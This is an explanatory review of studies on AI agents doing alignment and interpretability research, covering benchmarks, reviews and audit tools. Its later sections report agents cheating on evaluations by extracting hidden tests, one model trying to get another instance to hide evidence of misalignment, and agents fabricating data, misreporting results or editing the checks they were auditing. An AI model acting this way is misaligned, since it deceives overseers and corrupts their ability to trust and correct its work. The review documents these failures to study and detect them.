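Some research tasks come with a score. An agent that has to lower a model's error rate on a fixed test can make a change and keep it if the error rate falls. Other research starts from an open question, such as whether a language model's personality is made up of separate traits. To answer that, an agent also has to decide what would count as an answer, which experiments would be convincing and when to give up on an approach.

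So far, agents have done much better on tasks with a score to improve than on open questions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that open questions are also riskier to delegate to agents. They focus on alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. When people can't easily judge this research, it may look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.

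### Ten failures with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which agents had a score to improve. The study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. For each one, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had to find a way to retrain a small open model so that it misbehaved less.

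Four agents began by surveying the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same cycle:

- The agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, searches the web and chooses a method.
- It writes a short paper describing the method before it has seen any result.
- A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or train the small model to imitate a stronger one.
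- The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
- A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents to see.

Each cycle started in a fresh context, and the agent kept a file of what it had tried. The score came from three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

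closed = (score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, so they couldn't succeed by improving on only some of the benchmarks. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be 60%, but the geometric mean would be zero. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's results in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

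According to Anthropic's own summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For each failure, Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method that did best on this hidden benchmark and tested it further. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced bad behaviour in almost all the tests with the auditing agent Petri. The Petri result is the most convincing, because the researchers hadn't used Petri to choose the methods.

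These gains depended on good tests that people had already assembled. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

### Agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours.

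The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted their ideas without testing them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The highest of so many noisy scores will partly reflect luck.

For deception, the choice of comparison matters a lot. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for six human proposals. But the 20% is an average over the proposals, while the 85% is an average of the best results from several runs. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. Measured against the 85%, the best human proposal would have closed 65% of the gap if the 20% means percentage points, or about 71% if it means a relative gain, which is impressive for an untested idea.

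The agents' advantage seems to have come from fast testing more than from unusual ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published approach, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that the agents didn't need help choosing a method, although people had already chosen the problem and the tests.

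In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but couldn't change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Its solution used only about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Opus 4.8's ordinary training also had to address many problems besides these ten.

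### A record score on invented data

An agent that tries many ideas will probably find some that work only on the test it is using. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a post from March 2026, describes a project where this may have happened. A researcher asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve sparse autoencoders and left it running overnight. The benchmark was a synthetic model with about 16,000 features, all known in advance, so a program could check how well an autoencoder detected them.

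The best existing design had an F1 score of 0.88. Claude reached 0.95 by morning and 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from the researcher. The final score matched that of a logistic regression probe, a simple classifier whose performance the researcher had regarded as an upper limit. The average similarity between the learned and true feature directions also rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

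Claude's most original change came from a 2010 paper that the researcher didn't know. An ordinary sparse autoencoder picks its features after reading an activation once. Claude's version then looks at what those features fail to explain and corrects its first reading:

new scores = old scores + 0.3 · W(h − ĥ)

Here h is the activation, ĥ is the first reconstruction of it, and W is the matrix that turns an activation into a score for each feature. The autoencoder uses the new scores to pick its features again. A second idea, which gives more weight to examples that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, also came from a paper Claude had found. Of the other three improvements, two were already options in the researcher's code and one was the researcher's idea.

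The researcher then tried to confirm the gains on real language models but couldn't. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so the available benchmark, SAEBench, relies on several indirect measures. These are noisy and sometimes conflict, and a proper test of one change can cost over $1,000. The correction step seemed to break on language models at a strength of 0.3. At lower strengths, the researcher couldn't distinguish its effect from noise.

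The gain may therefore be specific to the synthetic model. The researcher suspected that Claude had over-optimised for it, and planned to check this by building a set of synthetic models with different properties. Unlike Chen and colleagues, the researcher hadn't kept a separate test hidden from the agent.

Claude's judgement was weaker than its coding. In one experiment, a bug prevented the new idea from running, but Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It also tended to keep building on its first successes and needed prompting to try something different. These habits do less harm when there is a good way to score each attempt, because another attempt takes only about 20 minutes of training, but on an open question, one wrong conclusion can misdirect the rest of the project.

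### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two such questions, each from an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The answers weren't online, and the agents had to work without seeing the papers. Each paper's authors, who had already spent months on the problem, reviewed the results.

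The researchers preferred this to submitting the agents' papers to a conference. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many generated papers and report only the accepted ones.

One question was whether researchers can describe a language model's personality as a position in a space of traits and control it by changing the model's weights. The other concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data but give no warning when their accuracy falls because new data differ from their examples. The agent had to design a detector that flags these failures without access to the correct answers, ignores harmless changes in the data, and uses something specific to this kind of model.

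Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, rented GPUs and access to the web. They did all the engineering, including repairing faulty GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable final draft. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen.

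The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personality traits | TabPFN detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, objected to the choice of traits and to how the agent measured them. The agent had studied five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", chosen without a principled reason, and the results didn't extend to ten. It trained models on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list, so a model that had only picked up the vocabulary would score well. The paper also reported that changing weights worked no better than changing activations when the comparison was fair, which left it unclear what the method was for.

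Africa did find one result interesting. A model trained on the style of misaligned answers adopted the style but didn't give harmful answers. He had expected the bad behaviour to spread.

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, called the argument for its main conclusion "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that no such signal would. It then proposed a detector that used only the model's predictions. On artificial changes to the data, the detector beat two published ones, with an AUROC of 0.76. On real changes, its AUROC fell to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The paper also described the detector in two incompatible ways, and Nguyen recognised each as existing work.

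### How the projects went wrong

Both authors thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested them on small, hand-made or artificial datasets, took weak results as refutations and moved on to less ambitious claims. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and didn't return to any of them, though it had more than 100 hours left.

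For both agents, a subagent that saw only the paper reviewed each draft as a conference referee would, and over fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, including the hand-picked traits and the overgeneral negative claim. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments.

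Part of the difficulty may be that a review is harder to act on than a benchmark score, which lets agents see at once whether a change has helped. The reviews mixed serious faults with minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that training could use AI reviews as a signal, but every paper the reviewing agent saw was poor, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good one.

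The agents also managed their resources badly. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though they could check how much was left at any time. They exceeded the conference's page limit too, which would have led to rejection without review.

To test whether the harness was to blame, the researchers repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent found and used a dataset with real changes, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

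Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that could answer half of all such questions would still fail both a quarter of the time. The reviewers are also coauthors of the study, knew that agents had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. Anthropic had restricted Claude Fable 5's abilities in AI research, so the study doesn't cover its strongest model.

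The detailed reviews are better evidence than the two rejections because they identify specific faults that readers can check, and the agents' own reviewer found many of the same ones. Anthropic's automated researchers also ran on Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain why they did so much better. But their task was easier in another way, since they only had to improve on existing models, not produce a paper good enough for a leading conference.

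### What the laboratories report about themselves

AI companies have far more examples of agents doing research than outsiders do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

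By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Failed runs count as much towards the total as successful runs of the same length.

OpenAI also used an agent to classify whether its researchers' tasks had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once. The analysis leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removes many open-ended ones. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents generated, and people still decided which ideas and results to pursue.

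Anthropic's index measures how much of the work Claude does on each task, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level called "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least "collaborated" on more than 90% of this work, doing large parts of the task under close direction. It did not work with full autonomy in any of the areas measured.

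To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated its level of automation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Because each kind of task was rated separately, Claude could lead every task in a project that a person had conceived and divided up.

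Both companies report their own figures and have a commercial interest in how capable their agents appear. Anthropic's index also relies on Claude to rate its own work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which included a staff survey that was an earlier attempt to measure this kind of use. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and objected to its sample size and the framing of its questions, among other things. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic now plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data and systems comparable to that of its own employees.

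### What a time horizon measures

METR also publishes a widely quoted measure called the time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, tests a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 16-hour horizon will fail about half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, but it may finish the others much faster than a person would.

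Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the most METR could measure without new tasks. The limit arises because a model that completes nearly all the available tasks has too few failures to show where its success rate would drop to half, so higher estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

METR's tasks also have defined criteria for success, so even a reliable horizon of several weeks wouldn't measure the judgement that agents lacked in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Those agents stopped looking for a better answer even though they had the time and money to run better experiments.

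## What errors do research agents make, and what catches them?

Researchers who calculate a time horizon assume that a model passes a task by doing the work. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model included code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

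The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

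### Errors in ordinary research

An agent can report a result without doing the work even when there are no hidden tests to steal, as in most research. Goodfire has seen agents invent data when a bug stopped them from finishing an experiment. In its example, an agent that can't download a dataset decides to draw the trend it expects the data to show. Agents also present weak results as strong ones, for instance by calling an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal" or featuring the one input in a hundred that worked. Some believe they have made a breakthrough when a bug in the code has produced 100% accuracy.

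An agent's report can also describe experiments the agent never ran. Chenhao Tan says in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on agents that study neural networks, that an agent may claim to have run ablations when its code contains none. One agent "validated" a circuit by checking that each component was on a list it had been given, without running the model.

Research agents seem to misattribute real numbers more often than they invent them. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied 135 papers that nine agents had written for a benchmark of open research problems. The benchmark's judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 21 of them for integrity, of which 11 were by Astra itself, six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5. Alfaqeeh and colleagues then hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers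 existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Checking only whether a number appeared in the files missed 87% to 95% of these misattributions.

### Shortcut or misreading?

The right remedy depends on whether the agent took a shortcut or misread its results. An investigator can call a shortcut deliberate if the agent's own record contains the fact or rule the agent went against. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case from Owen's *InnovationEval* study, in which agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, though their transcripts show they knew what they were doing. By contrast, the agent that rejected an idea for sparse autoencoders because a bug had stopped it from running seems to have made an honest mistake, which could only lower its own score.

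Errors that mostly help the agent's results also suggest shortcuts, because honest misreadings should hurt the results about as often as they help. An investigator can also repeat the task with the obstacle removed or the rule stated more clearly. If the behaviour becomes much rarer, it was probably a shortcut. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so this comparison needs many runs. The investigator can also show the same output to a fresh agent that has no hypothesis to defend. If the fresh agent misreads it too, a misunderstanding is the more likely explanation.

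None of these tests is conclusive, partly because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Models may also hide what they have done. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to have another instance conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught such behaviour, but says it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Agents with broad access to tools have also sometimes acted beyond what people had permitted.

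### A second model as critic

The simplest safeguard is to have another model read the work. Goodfire has used critics that review a finished experiment, critics that watch a session and intervene when the agent starts taking shortcuts, and critics that a researcher can question while the agent works. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Goodfire doesn't report how often its critics succeed.

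In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested how well an auditing agent could find planted errors. Their research agent had built a program that classifies variable stars. They took 50 claims from its report, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked an auditing agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to find the false ones. When the auditor could search the complete record of the research agent's code, queries and results, its F1 was 0.965. With only the report, its F1 was 0.268, so it must have missed most of the false claims.

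The record also has to be well organised. In a test on another agent's files, the researchers removed a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate its model. All three auditors missed the change because the evidence was scattered across experiments. The planted errors all contradicted the record, so the test doesn't show whether an auditor would notice that an accurately reported experiment was badly designed.

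An auditor caught one serious error that nobody had planted. While building a model of how mutations affect proteins, the agent downloaded the test data, despite instructions to avoid it. The auditor traced the download to a specific round. Because the system saves its state after each round, the researchers could return to an earlier state, block the download and rerun the later rounds.

AI judges differ in how strict they are. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, with a different model and harness, grade 30 of the agents' papers, and it passed twice as many as the original judge. Both judges ranked the developers in the same order, which is some evidence that Astra's high score didn't come only from grading its own work.

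An ordinary program can be more reliable than a model for checking individual numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote one that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the agent's files. It also tries slightly different numbers, and certifies a claim only if the original number fits best. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 certified claims to the right source. A verifier running Claude Opus 5.5 recognised more of the valid claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. But the program certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were also traceable, so its failure to certify a number is not evidence that the number is wrong.

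Using several critics helps less if they all notice the same things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. AI reviewers also raised points that no human reviewer had, and the scientists judged 81.8% of these to be correct. In a survey after the AAAI-26 conference tried AI reviews, 53.9% of respondents found them useful, but 49.4% thought the reviews missed points that a human would probably have caught (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026)).

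### Rerunning the code

Reading a report isn't enough to establish that an experiment works. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, which reads interpretability studies and reruns them. It checks whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code runs and does what the report describes, and whether a new agent can reproduce the findings. The new agent gets the plan and the code but not the report, so it can't copy the original conclusions.

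MechEvalAgent evaluated 30 studies, 20 produced by agents and ten written by people. Half of the agents' studies were replications of known results, and half were answers to open questions. Human experts using the same checklists found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these (77%) and reported another 51 that the experts had overlooked. It agreed with the experts on over 80% of checks. Versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed on about 45% and tended to fail work that the experts had passed.

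Some of the 51 extra failures may be false alarms, because MechEvalAgent ran three times and failed an item if any run failed it. This rule also catches more real problems. The experts rated its judgements above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they had co-written the paper, and only one of them examined each study.

The experts missed a failure in an agent's replication of a circuit that completes acronyms. The agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's outputs and the full model's, but the rerun gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. This made its result look worse, so it was probably being careless or trying to save time, not trying to inflate the score.

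In another study, an agent tried to replicate the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John and concluded that its results "strongly" supported the published explanation. But its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which means it favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating a memorised conclusion, a known risk with this circuit.

Rerunning an experiment can't show that it was the right one to run, just as Lean can't detect a wrongly stated theorem. The failures that only the experts found tended to involve interpretation. For example, in a study of multilingual instructions, an agent reported a neuron's effect as +0.13 across the whole task, but the figure came from translation alone.

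The evaluator can also make mistakes. In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, though its instructions forbade it. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and tracked changes through version control. MechEvalAgent also sometimes changed its copy of the code before rerunning it. In those cases, a successful rerun is weak evidence that the original code works.

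### New cases and known answers

A reproducible result may still hold only for the model or data that the agent used. MechEvalAgent therefore looks for the same effect in another model and in new data, with up to three attempts to find suitable ones. This kind of test would expose a method that works on only one benchmark, which may be true of Claude's improvements to sparse autoencoders.

The generalisation test is easy to pass, because a single successful example is enough. With some models, MechEvalAgent checked only whether early layers played a similar role, which the human experts considered insufficient. A failure is also hard to interpret, since a mechanism may exist in one model and not in another. Tan notes that even human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise.

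Known-answer controls test an agent's method. If an agent reports that a classifier can read a model's confidence from its activations with 100% accuracy, the agent can shuffle the labels, retrain the classifier and test it on new examples. Accuracy should fall to chance, and if it doesn't, the labels are probably leaking into the data. In one study that MechEvalAgent checked, an agent claimed to have found an important circuit even though, in its own control, removing the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

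Researchers can also plant false results to see whether an agent questions them. In *InquiTree* (2026), many models shown fake results outside an investigation recognised them only about half the time, roughly as often as they would by guessing. The rate could be even lower during a continuing investigation. The benchmark counts a fake as detected only if the agent immediately repeats the study, so it would miss an agent that became suspicious later. But the result suggests that an agent may judge its own surprising findings poorly, particularly when it already has a coherent explanation.

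### Fixing the analysis in advance

An agent that tries many analyses can choose the one that gives the best result. Writing down the hypothesis, method and measure of success beforehand makes this choice visible. In Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures, for example, the agents had to describe each method before seeing its score.

MechEvalAgent compares the plan with the code, which can reveal that an agent has quietly replaced the planned method with one that gave a better result. The plan and the code didn't match in 23.3% of the studies, although some of these were written by humans and had incomplete published code. Bai and colleagues didn't test whether requiring a plan reduces agents' errors.

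An agent could also pass their check by rewriting its plan after seeing the results, because the check uses the final version of the plan. To prevent this, someone would have to save the original where the agent can't change it. Even a fixed plan doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion. The agent that claimed strong support from a −4.2% result had carried out all five steps of its plan.

### When the benchmark is wrong

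When OpenAI audited coding benchmarks, it found that tests sometimes reject an agent's correct solution. Tu, Wang and colleagues automated this kind of audit in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026). Their system, BenchGuard, gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and computing environment, and asks it to find inconsistencies between them.

In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, the audits found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors later confirmed. Nine subject experts had already helped review the tasks. The instructions for one task require a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a string of characters, but the scoring program checks for the name "Foscarnet" and so rejects an answer in the required format.

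Tu and colleagues also tested BenchGuard on 50 bioinformatics tasks in which experts had independently corrected 24 problems. Five models together identified 20 of these (83.3%), while the best single model identified 13 (54.2%). Models can therefore complement one another in this kind of audit, despite the overlap between AI reviewers. All five spotted a problem that the experts had missed, a reference solution that silently excluded two samples. The audit cost less than $15.

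The models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor. Of the 272 that didn't match an expert correction, the researchers judged 24 to be strong candidates for real inconsistencies, and these fell into five distinct groups of problems. Sorting the 272 took less than an hour, which is manageable for 50 tasks, but it requires someone who understands the subject.

### Can people keep up?

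Human experts can judge whether a question matters and whether an experiment answers it, but checking the details takes them a long time. Bai and colleagues' experts spent an average of 2.2 hours on each study, while MechEvalAgent usually evaluated agents' work in under 30 minutes and human work in about an hour.

Experts also miss a lot when they have little time. Queen and colleagues gave eight reviewers an hour to find planted errors in an agent's paper. The four who had only the paper and its code found one planted error between them. The other four could also question an auditing agent with access to the full record, and they found an average of 3.5 each. The groups were very small, and the reviewers may also have found errors that nobody had planted, but the difference is large.

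Software companies already face this problem on a larger scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

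He and colleagues estimated the effect of AI by comparing the change in developers' monthly output after they started using it with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. In their preferred statistical model, adopting AI and then using it more heavily was associated with about 1.46 times as many pull requests by April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

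| Review of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment in a human review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. These review figures only describe changes over time, whereas the comparison of developers was meant to isolate the effect of AI.

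The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But this measure can miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so other companies may see a smaller increase in output and less pressure on reviewers.

Goodfire expects unread experiments to cause less trouble than unread code. Agents can build an application so complex that people no longer understand it and need agents for every later repair. Goodfire calls this "deep" validation debt. Unread experiments create "shallow" debt, because researchers can pursue related questions without reading those experiments.

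This seems right as long as nobody relies on the unread results, but agents working in parallel often use one another's findings to decide what to try next.
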